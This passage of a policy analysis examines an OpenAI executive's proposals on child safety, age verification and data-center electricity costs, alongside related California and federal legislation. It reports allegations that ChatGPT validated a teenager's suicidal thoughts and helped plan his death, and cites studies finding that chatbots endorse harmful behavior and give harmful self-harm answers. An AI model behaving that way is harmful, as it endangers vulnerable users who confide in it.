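On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors found only that the three-year limit for bringing the claims had passed and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a nonprofit.

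Two of Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear that case in March 2027. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), the companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the chatbot market, and the case does not concern OpenAI's structure. After the Oakland verdict, Musk said he would appeal the first case to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. To reopen the question of the charity's assets there, he would first have to show that he had sued in time. The attorneys general of Delaware and California would not have to show this to enforce the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025.

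## Age verification and other protections for children

Lehane introduces his fourth proposal with the slogan "AI knows a lot, but parents know best". He wants the law to make AI companies verify their users' ages, which he says the country failed to do with social media. He also wants time limits, "no companion bots for kids", real control for parents, and child-safety rules within a single national standard for AI. But he also calls for AI tools that help children learn.

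A companion bot is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies market some chatbots, including Replika and the characters on Character.AI, for that purpose. But people also confide in ChatGPT, and Altman has said it can "act like a friend", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a child-safety bill. Lehane does not say which chatbots he would keep from children. The restriction would mostly affect OpenAI's competitors unless it covered ChatGPT, in which case teenagers would lose access to OpenAI's main product.

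### The evidence of harm

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and helped him plan his death.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal for years before he used it. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

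Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still do harm in its other messages. It is much harder to establish whether he would have lived without the chatbot. OpenAI's argument about parental consent also supports Lehane's proposal, because the company had a rule for minors but did not check which users were minors.

By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists eight cases since late 2023 in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence by teenagers and young adults. In three of those cases the user was 18 or older, so rules for minors would not have applied.

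Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. Surveys show that chatbot use is widespread among teenagers, but they differ on how much of it is for companionship. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,450 that fall and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Only 9% used Character.AI, and 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Many of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey were probably thinking of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, or had tried a companion only once or twice.

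Some of this use may help. In a 2025 survey in *JAMA Network Open*, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and more than 90% of those said it had helped. But people don't always judge the advice they get well. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and a Stanford study cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that AI endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did.

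In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, repeatedly sent ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The result shows that ChatGPT's safeguards often failed at the time. It is little evidence of the risk today, because the group chose the prompts and judged the responses itself, and OpenAI has changed its models since.

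The evidence is strongest for rules about what a chatbot does when a child is in danger. It is much weaker for limits on how many hours a child may use one, because no study has shown that a particular amount of use is harmful.

### Three ways to check an age

Unless a company treats every user as a child, it has to check everyone in some way to identify the minors. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, and companies mostly use three methods.

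The first is a document check, in which the user uploads a driver's license or passport, often with a selfie to show that the document is theirs. This gives an exact date of birth, but it excludes people without identification and creates a collection of documents that hackers could steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor may have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

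Facial age estimation software needs only a photo or short video, and it estimates age by comparing the face with those of people whose ages are known. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs on about 11.5 million government photos. On visa photos, the most accurate program was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

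An average error of three years is a serious problem around age 18, because the software will mistake many 16-year-olds for adults and many 19-year-olds for minors. A company can set the cutoff at an estimated age of 25, for example, but then most people between 18 and 24 have to prove their age another way. The software is somewhat more accurate if its makers train it on teenagers. In a 2025 trial for the Australian government, it estimated school students' ages to within 18 months 85% of the time, Australia's ABC reported.

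Behavioral age prediction uses a model to estimate whether an account's owner is a minor from patterns in how the account is used. Users don't have to provide anything, which makes this the most convenient method, but it is also the hardest to evaluate from outside because the data belong to the company. Government testers can photograph volunteers to test age estimation from faces, but they cannot easily recreate months of a teenager's conversations.

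### OpenAI's age-prediction model

OpenAI chose to predict users' ages from their behavior. It announced the plan in September 2025, three weeks after the Raine family sued the company, and wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. It began the rollout on January 20, 2026.

OpenAI's age-prediction model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how use changes over time, and the user's stated age, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the model estimates that the user is under 18, or if its estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Adults wrongly flagged as minors can restore full access by sending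 a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

OpenAI published no error rates with the announcement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March that the model had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. A policymaker also needs to know how often it classifies adults as minors, because a model can catch nearly every minor if it also flags many adults.

Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors. Its model correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

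| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the flagged accounts (45 of 135) belong to adults, even though the model classifies 95% of adults correctly. If only 50 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, it would flag 45 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. On a service with 100 million adult users, a 5% error rate would mean that five million adults had to send a selfie or accept the version for teenagers.

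How much these mistakes matter depends on what happens to a flagged account. An adult who loses access to violent role play until they take a selfie is only slightly inconvenienced. If the law banned minors from the service, the same mistake would lock an adult out. Failing to flag minors also matters more if companies use the check to decide who may see adult material. OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content when it launched the age prediction model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI put that plan on hold in March.

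Teenagers also have little reason to give their real ages or link a parent's account, as Semafor points out. The model partly addresses that problem, but teenagers may learn which habits make an account look adult, and some will use a parent's account. Anthropic takes the simpler approach of requiring users to state that they are over 18, though a teenager can enter a false birthday.

In August OpenAI built a separate product that uses the model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version, which has study tools and more parental controls. Users are automatically placed in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the model classifies them as minors.

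### California's ballot measures

An earlier fight in California over children and chatbots explains much of what Lehane wrote in his essay. In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a bill to bar companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexual exchanges. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October because he thought it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

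He signed SB 243, a milder bill, on the day of the veto. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

Common Sense Media then filed a ballot measure that month with new bans on the AI systems children could use. In December OpenAI filed a competing measure that largely repeated an existing law, SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's could have blocked the stricter rules. CalMatters (2026) reported that critics called it manipulative.

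On January 9, ten days before Lehane's essay, the two organizations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, companies would have had to:

- use age assurance and apply protective settings to users under 18;
- stop their chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent;
- give parents controls, and alert them to signs of self-harm;
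- end advertising targeted at children, and sell or share their data only with a parent's consent;
- assess the risks to children every year and undergo independent audits.

OpenAI accepted much more regulation than it had proposed in December. In return, Common Sense Media dropped a ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of erotic conversation and an unrelated ban on smartphones in schools. Lehane called the result a model for other states, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). His essay follows the measure closely, but it calls for a ban on companion bots for minors, which the measure only restricted.

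Other child-safety groups thought the joint measure was too weak. Common Cause's *Concerns Parents and Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), their February letter to legislators, argued that it would exempt AI companies from protections already in California law. The measure covered only "severe harms", which the groups said left out mental and emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. Any later change would have needed a two-thirds vote in the legislature. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett, who directs one of the groups, said this would make it hard to respond to new dangers. He also complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone.

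Common Sense Media did not answer these points directly, but said the measure would be the country's strongest law on AI and young people, whether voters or legislators passed it. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had presented the deal as a way to get most of what he wanted by any political means available. That was a reasonable strategy after a veto, and the threat of a ballot measure may have made legislators act faster. But a weak measure that was hard to amend could have been worse for children than waiting a year for a better bill.

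The campaign needed 874,641 signatures by late June, but it stopped long before then and the measure never reached voters. On February 12, two advocacy groups welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead, in a statement published by Fairplay (2026). A wider coalition wrote to OpenAI in March demanding that it withdraw the measure completely, because the company had only put it on hold.

### What SB 1119 requires

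The dispute moved to the legislature, where State Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks built on the joint measure with SB 1119, supported by Common Sense Media. Legislators named the bill "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine and passed it on August 31, 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10. Most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027.

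The law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) lets companies choose between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections meant for children. Under the second option, a company may not loosen the time limits and other parental defaults for anyone unless it actually knows that the person is an adult. Few companies with general-purpose chatbots are likely to choose this option, since adults would have to prove their age to chat for more than two hours a day.

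Companies that determine ages must start with a signal from the user's phone or computer, under AB 1043, a 2025 state law. From 2027, a parent who sets up a device for a child can enter the child's age, and the device will tell apps only whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. The signal reveals very little about the user, but it relies on what the parent enters, so it is not verification in the usual sense. A teenager can get around it by setting up their own phone or borrowing an adult's. If the signal is unavailable, the company must rely on an age determination under another state law.

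Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are off, though companies can provide memory to 16- and 17-year-olds with extra safeguards. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks.

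If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child, California's chatbot law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. It must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The law is more flexible than Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which says that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

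Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages. The law also covers severe psychological harm. Critics had said the joint measure limited families' lawsuits and ignored emotional distress. Legislators gave them more on both points than Common Sense Media had obtained from OpenAI.

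OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 on the day it passed. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised the bill for its age checks, audits and parental controls, and for preserving "responsible uses" of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had not been among the bill's listed supporters in early July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed a version stricter in several ways. That version required annual audits and notice to parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk, and it allowed punitive damages. The final law requires audits every two years, starting by 2029, and lets families recover only their actual losses.

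Other changes made the bill stricter. The earlier version would have turned off push notifications only at certain hours, while the final law turns them off by default at all times. OpenAI's late endorsement does not prove that it asked for the weaker provisions, and trade associations had objected to many of them. But the company waited until the final terms were known, and by then opposing a nearly unanimous bill named after Adam Raine would have been politically damaging.

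SB 1119 also departs from Lehane's proposal to ban companion bots for minors. It lets minors use them, within limits. California's definition covers any chatbot capable of meeting a person's social needs and sustaining a relationship, and the committee's staff concluded that it can include ChatGPT. A ban using that definition would have barred teenagers from using the product OpenAI had just built for them.

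### Bills in Congress and the fight over preemption

The federal bill closest to Lehane's wording is the GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. According to The Fulcrum, it would ban minors from using AI companions, require companies to verify ages and disclose that their chatbots are not human, and impose civil and criminal penalties. Minors could still use general chatbots like ChatGPT, which the bill distinguishes from companions.

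| | Age check | Companion bots for minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane's essay | Required | Banned | Not stated |
| Joint ballot measure | Required | Allowed, with limits | State attorney general |
| SB 1119 | Required, unless everyone gets a child's protections | Allowed, with limits | Prosecutors and harmed families |
| GUARD Act | Required | Banned | Civil and criminal penalties |

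The line between companions and other chatbots will be hard to apply. A company could call its product an assistant and still give it a flirtatious personality, while a strict reading might also cover a tutor that remembers a student's name and asks about their day. Mollenkamp found in CQ-Roll Call that, despite bipartisan support in the Senate, questions remained about which bots to regulate and how far Congress could go without infringing free speech and privacy.

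House Republicans outlined their own package, the KIDS Act, in March. It includes parental controls, a ban on advertising targeted at minors, and provisions to promote age verification, according to Rep. Guthrie's office (2026). Another House bill would create a legal framework for age verification, according to an article posted by Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026). In *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of its policy newsletter, OpenAI endorsed a child-safety bill from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. On August 31, O'Leary still wrote of "the absence of federal action". These bills, like the workforce bills, will lapse if they have not passed by early January 2027.

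Preemption is one of the main obstacles. The national standard that Lehane wants could set minimum rules for every company and still let California enforce SB 1119, or it could replace California's rules, even where the federal ones were weaker.

Companies argue that they cannot build a different chatbot for each state. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), published by ITIF, a technology think tank. Many parents' groups and Democrats reply that Congress has failed for years to pass children's online safety laws, and that a federal ceiling on state rules would keep them fixed while the technology changed.

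In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump told officials to prepare a bill that would preempt such laws but leave state child-safety protections in place. Semafor reported that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress consider age-assurance requirements that were "commercially reasonable" and protected privacy. An exception for state child-safety laws would probably protect SB 1119, but it would undercut the single standard Lehane wants.

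OpenAI has since accepted state rules as a temporary measure. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts.

### Privacy and free speech

Critics of age verification worry most about its effects on adults. Brown (2026) warns in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread ID Checks* that the GUARD Act could make people show identification to use ordinary services. As introduced, the bill would have frozen existing chatbot accounts until their owners verified their age with an ID or another reliable method. Senator Alex Padilla of California supported the bill in committee but raised concerns about privacy.

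People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, so linking an account to a passport is riskier than showing one to buy beer, and some adults would stop asking about these subjects if they had to do it. OpenAI's approach spares most people from showing ID, as Jones notes, but the model has to monitor everyone's habits to find the minors. California's device signal is the least intrusive of these methods, but also one of the easiest to evade. More reliable checks generally require collecting more information.

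Parental alerts raise a different privacy problem. A teenager who is being abused at home, or who is gay and has not told their parents, may confide in a chatbot because they expect the conversation to stay private. SB 1119 requires companies to warn teenagers with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. It also allows companies to withhold an alert that would risk serious harm to the child, but a company will often have only the conversation to judge that risk by.

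In June 2025, the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages, a major victory for supporters of age checks. But that decision concerned material that minors have no constitutional right to see. Most of a chatbot's output is homework help, recipes and other speech that is lawful for everyone, so a court could be much more skeptical of requiring an age check to use ChatGPT.

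Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all is also unsettled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that the First Amendment does not protect AI "operating on its own", a phrase from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The committee's opinion is not neutral, because its chair, Bauer-Kahan, was one of the bill's authors. Sunstein himself warns that restricting AI can violate people's rights, including those of users who want to read its output. In a Florida lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

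Rules aimed at specific conduct, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm, are the most likely to survive a legal challenge. An adult who did that could face legal liability too. Vaguer rules are easier to challenge. Startups objected to an earlier ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses, but the wording in the final law, which targets praise "disproportionate to the context", is not much clearer.

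TechNet, a technology trade group, pointed out that California's time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. Parents can raise the limit, but only if they have an account linked to their child's. A student whose parents never set one up would be cut off after two hours, even with a good reason to continue.

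## Data centers, electricity supply and household bills

In his fifth proposal, "Treat infrastructure as destiny", Lehane calls for "massive investment in energy and data infrastructure". Data centers house computer servers, and the largest ones for AI can use as much electricity as a city. Lehane wants data centers to lower electricity costs, create union jobs, strengthen the grid in emergencies and speed up the development of clean, reliable energy "from geothermal to nuclear".

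He does not say who should pay. Three months earlier, in a letter to the White House's science policy office, Lehane (2025) had asked the government to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centers, offer grants and loans to their suppliers, and speed up permits and power lines. Under these proposals, taxpayers would have covered part of the cost.

The proposal ends by predicting that "not even Sen. Bernie Sanders could oppose data centers that cut costs", modernize energy, create union jobs and help beat China. Sanders had called for a halt to all data center construction about a month before the proposal came out, and in 2026 he and Ocasio-Cortez put the idea into the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. By May he was also proposing to work with China on AI safety and to protect workers from displacement, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

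Lehane could reply that few data centers yet meet his conditions. But Sanders also has objections that lower power bills would not address. In a video quoted by The Greek Courier (2026), he warned of mass job loss and growing isolation among young people, and said that "a handful of multibillionaires" should not decide the future of AI.

### China's lead in power plants

Lehane supports the proposal by noting that China added about 440 gigawatts (GW) of energy capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. A gigawatt is roughly the maximum output of one large nuclear reactor.

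The US figure is right. Generating companies added 50.5 GW, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024*. The Chinese figure is slightly high. China's energy agency reported 373 GW of new renewable capacity, 86% of all capacity added, according to Xinhua's *Renewable energy accounts for 56 pct of China's total installed capacity* (2025). That implies a total of about 434 GW. Wang (2025), in *Monthly China Energy Update*, gives 429 GW after retirements, and Lehane used the same number in his October letter. China therefore added more than eight times as much as the United States, or about twice as much per person.

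A power plant's capacity is the most it can produce at one moment, while the energy customers use is output added up over time. One gigawatt (GW) of solar panels that averages 15% of capacity produces about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.15). One gigawatt of nuclear power running at 90% produces about 7.9 TWh, six times as much.

Wind and solar made up 83% of the capacity China added. Chinese wind and solar farms generated 1,830 TWh in 2024, about 17% of what they would have produced at full output all year. Adjusting for actual output also shrinks the American figure, since 61% of US additions were solar, according to Utility Dive (2025), and about a fifth were batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. The United States added more than 25 times as much solar as nuclear capacity in 2024, according to FERC data reported by Electrek (2025), but the new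 solar will probably generate only seven times as much electricity as the new nuclear.

The gap in electricity actually generated is smaller, partly because many of China's new plants started late in the year and its coal plants ran for fewer hours. China's output rose by 4.6%, or about 410 TWh, according to Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*. US output rose by 3%, or about 125 TWh, so China's increase was a little over three times as large.

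China's lead is real, but the figures also fit Lehane's argument badly because China built that lead mostly with wind and solar, which he does not mention. Hydropower and nuclear together supplied only 4% of its new capacity. New reactors also take too long to help power the data centers that companies are building now. According to Lehane's letter, OpenAI's own sites use natural gas and solar.

In the letter, Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. The US record is 58 GW, set in 2002, and nearly all of that capacity burned natural gas, according to EIA (2025). There are obstacles besides money. Lehane noted that one transmission line in the Midwest had taken 13 years to finish and that buyers often waited more than two years for critical equipment.

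### How a data center changes other people's bills

A utility's fuel costs rise with every unit of electricity it sells. It also has fixed costs, such as power lines, poles and plants, which it recovers from customers over decades. A new data center adds to sales and usually to fixed costs, and other customers' bills depend on which grows faster.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) and charges everyone the same rate. A 500-megawatt (MW) data center that runs at 80% of its maximum would buy another 3.5 TWh a year. The table shows what a household using 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month would pay toward the fixed costs.

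| | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Cost per kWh | Household's monthly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0¢ | $90 |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $1.1 billion | 13.5 TWh | 8.1¢ | $73 |
| Data center needs new lines and plants | $1.5 billion | 13.5 TWh | 11.1¢ | $100 |

The household gains if the new equipment costs less than $350 million a year and loses if it costs more. It also loses if the utility builds the equipment but the data center never opens, because the costs remain without the extra sales.

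In some regions, data centers can also raise bills through capacity prices. Grid operators there hold auctions in which power plants are paid to promise to be available when demand is highest. Every plant that wins gets the same price. If demand grows faster than companies can build plants, the price rises for all the capacity in the region, including existing plants. A household can therefore pay more because of a data center in another state.

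PJM runs the largest such market and operates the grid for about 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia. Its capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024. It reached $333.44, the maximum allowed, in the December 2025 auction for the year starting in June 2027. For a household that needs 3 kilowatts at the moment of peak demand, that raises the cost from about $2.60 a month to about $30, though actual bills depend on the supplier's contracts.

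### Which effect has been larger

Until about 2024, the benefit of spreading fixed costs seems to have been larger in most of the country. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in states where electricity use grew and rise in states where it shrank. On average, a 10% increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, or about $5 a month less for the household in the example. The researchers attributed most price increases to other causes, such as the cost of replacing old lines, wildfires in California and natural gas prices.

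This is the best evidence for Lehane's claim that data centers can lower costs, but it covers a period when many utilities had spare capacity. It also reflects growth in demand from all sources, not only data centers, and a state's average price can fall while households pay more.

In PJM the opposite effect has been larger since June 2025, when the first big increase in capacity prices reached customers. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculated that data centers accounted for $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion that customers would pay under three successive auctions. That is about $115 a year for each person in the region, though businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay much of it. The estimate includes data centers that were planned but not yet built, so customers began paying for some of this demand before it existed.

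The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that utilities in seven PJM states passed $4.3 billion in costs on to customers in 2024 for lines that connected data centers to the grid.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In December 2024 its legislature's research agency, JLARC, found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them under existing rates. But it expected demand to outpace supply, and estimated that a typical household served by Dominion Energy could be paying $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, adjusted for inflation. Fair rates would not prevent all of this increase, because everyone pays more for power when it is scarce.

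A 2025 study that Amazon commissioned from the consultancy E3 found that Amazon's data centers paid utilities more than they cost to serve. That may well be true, and it is compatible with the findings from PJM, because a company can cover its utility's cost of serving it and still push up the regional price of capacity.

### How large-load tariffs assign the costs

A large-load tariff is an electricity rate that makes very large customers, such as data centers, pay the costs they add to the grid. Regulators usually set a minimum size for the customers it covers, require a contract of ten years or more, and make the customer pay for most of the power it has reserved even if it uses less. The customer may also have to put up collateral and pay a fee if it leaves early.

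In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved one of the first minimum-payment rules for data centers, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. If a company reserves 500 MW and uses only 200 MW, it pays for 425 MW. Without the minimum, it would pay for 200 MW, and other customers would have to cover most of the cost of the equipment the utility had built for the remaining 300 MW.

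The tariff also discouraged speculative requests. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 GW of connections, and the total fell to about 13 GW once they had to make a financial commitment. Many had probably asked several utilities for power and meant to build in only one place. Virginia's regulators approved similar terms for Dominion in November 2025, with 14-year contracts, starting in January 2027.

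These tariffs work well for the costs of lines, substations and plants that a utility builds for a particular customer. They do much less about regional capacity prices, which no single utility controls. Regulators also have to decide which costs a data center caused. The cost of a line to its gate is easy to assign, but a new regional transmission line may also serve a growing suburb and a wind farm.

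Data centers could reduce the need for new power plants by using less power during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut back for the equivalent of 0.25% of the year. A Texas law passed that year requires new customers of 75 MW or more to cut back in emergencies. Lehane wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI designs its data centers to do this, which is probably the most practical way to meet his promise to strengthen the grid. A company that cuts back would lose valuable computing time, so without a rule or a payment it has a reason to keep its data centers running.

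### Jobs and tax revenue

Data centers create many jobs during construction and few afterward. JLARC found that a typical building in Virginia employs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 full-time workers once it opens, roughly half of them contractors. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that 1,500 people were building the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, in Abilene, Texas, and that the complex was expected to employ about 100 once finished.

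Construction can still support a trade for years if companies keep building. OpenAI's plans for the next five years will require about 20% of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, such as specialized electricians and mechanics, according to an analysis it commissioned, which Lehane cites in the October letter. That would be good for electricians' pay, but it could also make houses and factories more expensive to build until more people have trained.

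Whether these are union jobs depends on the contracts. About one in ten US construction workers belongs to a union. Under a project labor agreement, a developer and unions settle pay and conditions before work starts. In its June agenda, OpenAI supported incentives to use such agreements, which is weaker than a promise to sign one at every site.

Supporters usually emphasize tax revenue more than permanent jobs. Fortune (2025) reported their argument that the projects bring growth and revenue to stagnant regions. JLARC found that data centers supplied 31% of local government revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. Data centers add few children to schools and few cars to the roads, so a county can spend most of that money on other services. Susan Kraut, who runs the chamber of commerce in Effingham County, Georgia, told Data Centre Magazine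 that OpenAI's planned campus there would bring work to local contractors and reduce pressure on homeowners.

Tax breaks can cancel much of the benefit, and often the state loses revenue while a county gains it. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A town that negotiates well can still gain a great deal, but people in the next town may get noise and higher bills without the revenue.

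Lehane also argues, in both the essay and the letter, that more computing power makes AI cheaper to provide, including to free users, and helps the United States stay ahead of China. These national benefits do not depend on which town hosts the servers, which helps explain why people can support AI development in general while opposing a data center nearby.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI promised in January 2026 that its Stargate sites would not raise residents' electricity costs. Microsoft had made a similar commitment a week earlier, saying it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates that covered the full cost of the new power plants and lines its data centers needed, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI also said that residents and local officials would help shape a community plan for each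 site.

In June, OpenAI again committed to "paying our own way on energy" and supported laws that would require state regulators to create large-load tariffs. In August, its head of computing infrastructure wrote to Governor Greg Abbott that AI infrastructure should pay its own way in Texas too (Ruddarraju, 2026).

This is a lower standard than the one in Lehane's essay, where data centers "should lower electricity costs", but it is still demanding if OpenAI means it literally. A company can fairly easily prove that it pays its own electricity bills and connection costs. To avoid raising prices at all in a region like PJM, it would also have to add enough new supply, or cut its power use often enough, to offset its effect on the capacity auction.

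OpenAI published its most detailed commitments on November 5, two days after the election, in OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Under a "National Community Compact", the company promises to:

- pay for its electricity and the infrastructure that serves its sites, with financial guarantees in case it delays or cancels a project;
- publish construction plans and report its use of water and electricity;
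- commission independent noise studies;
- negotiate without requiring public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets.

OpenAI also began calling data centers "compute campuses". It argues that regular hardware upgrades will provide lasting work for skilled workers and local suppliers (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*). The brand strategist Allen Adamson told Sataua that changing a name doesn't solve a problem.

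The timing made the compact look like a response to the vote. OpenAI said it had been working on the pledges beforehand (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*), and Lehane had used the new name in a memo that Politico published the day before the election. He also wrote on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action".

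None of these pledges is binding on its own. A resident whose bill goes up has no contract with OpenAI to enforce, and the company can change its policy. The commitments become enforceable when regulators put them in a tariff or a developer agrees to them in a contract with a utility or local government. The financial guarantees could be valuable because a utility can collect on them without proving that OpenAI broke a pledge.

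The compact is also narrow, giving residents a say only in future sites that OpenAI owns and operates. Other companies develop many of the data centers OpenAI uses. Related Digital developed the one in Saline, Michigan, for Oracle and OpenAI, and residents protested there in July. SB Energy is developing the site in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI is planning a separate compact for Ohio, with "specific, public measures" and annual reports on hiring, water and energy. Local agreements like this may cover some of what the main compact leaves out.

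OpenAI says it has committed $80 million in Effingham County, Georgia, beyond its taxes, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students. The campus there will eventually use 3.2 GW. In his October letter, Lehane put the cost of nearly 7 GW of Stargate sites at more than $400 billion. At that rate, the Georgia campus would cost about $180 billion. The $80 million is a lot of money for the county but very little for OpenAI, at less than 0.05% of the campus's estimated cost.

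### Moratorium proposals and campaign advertising

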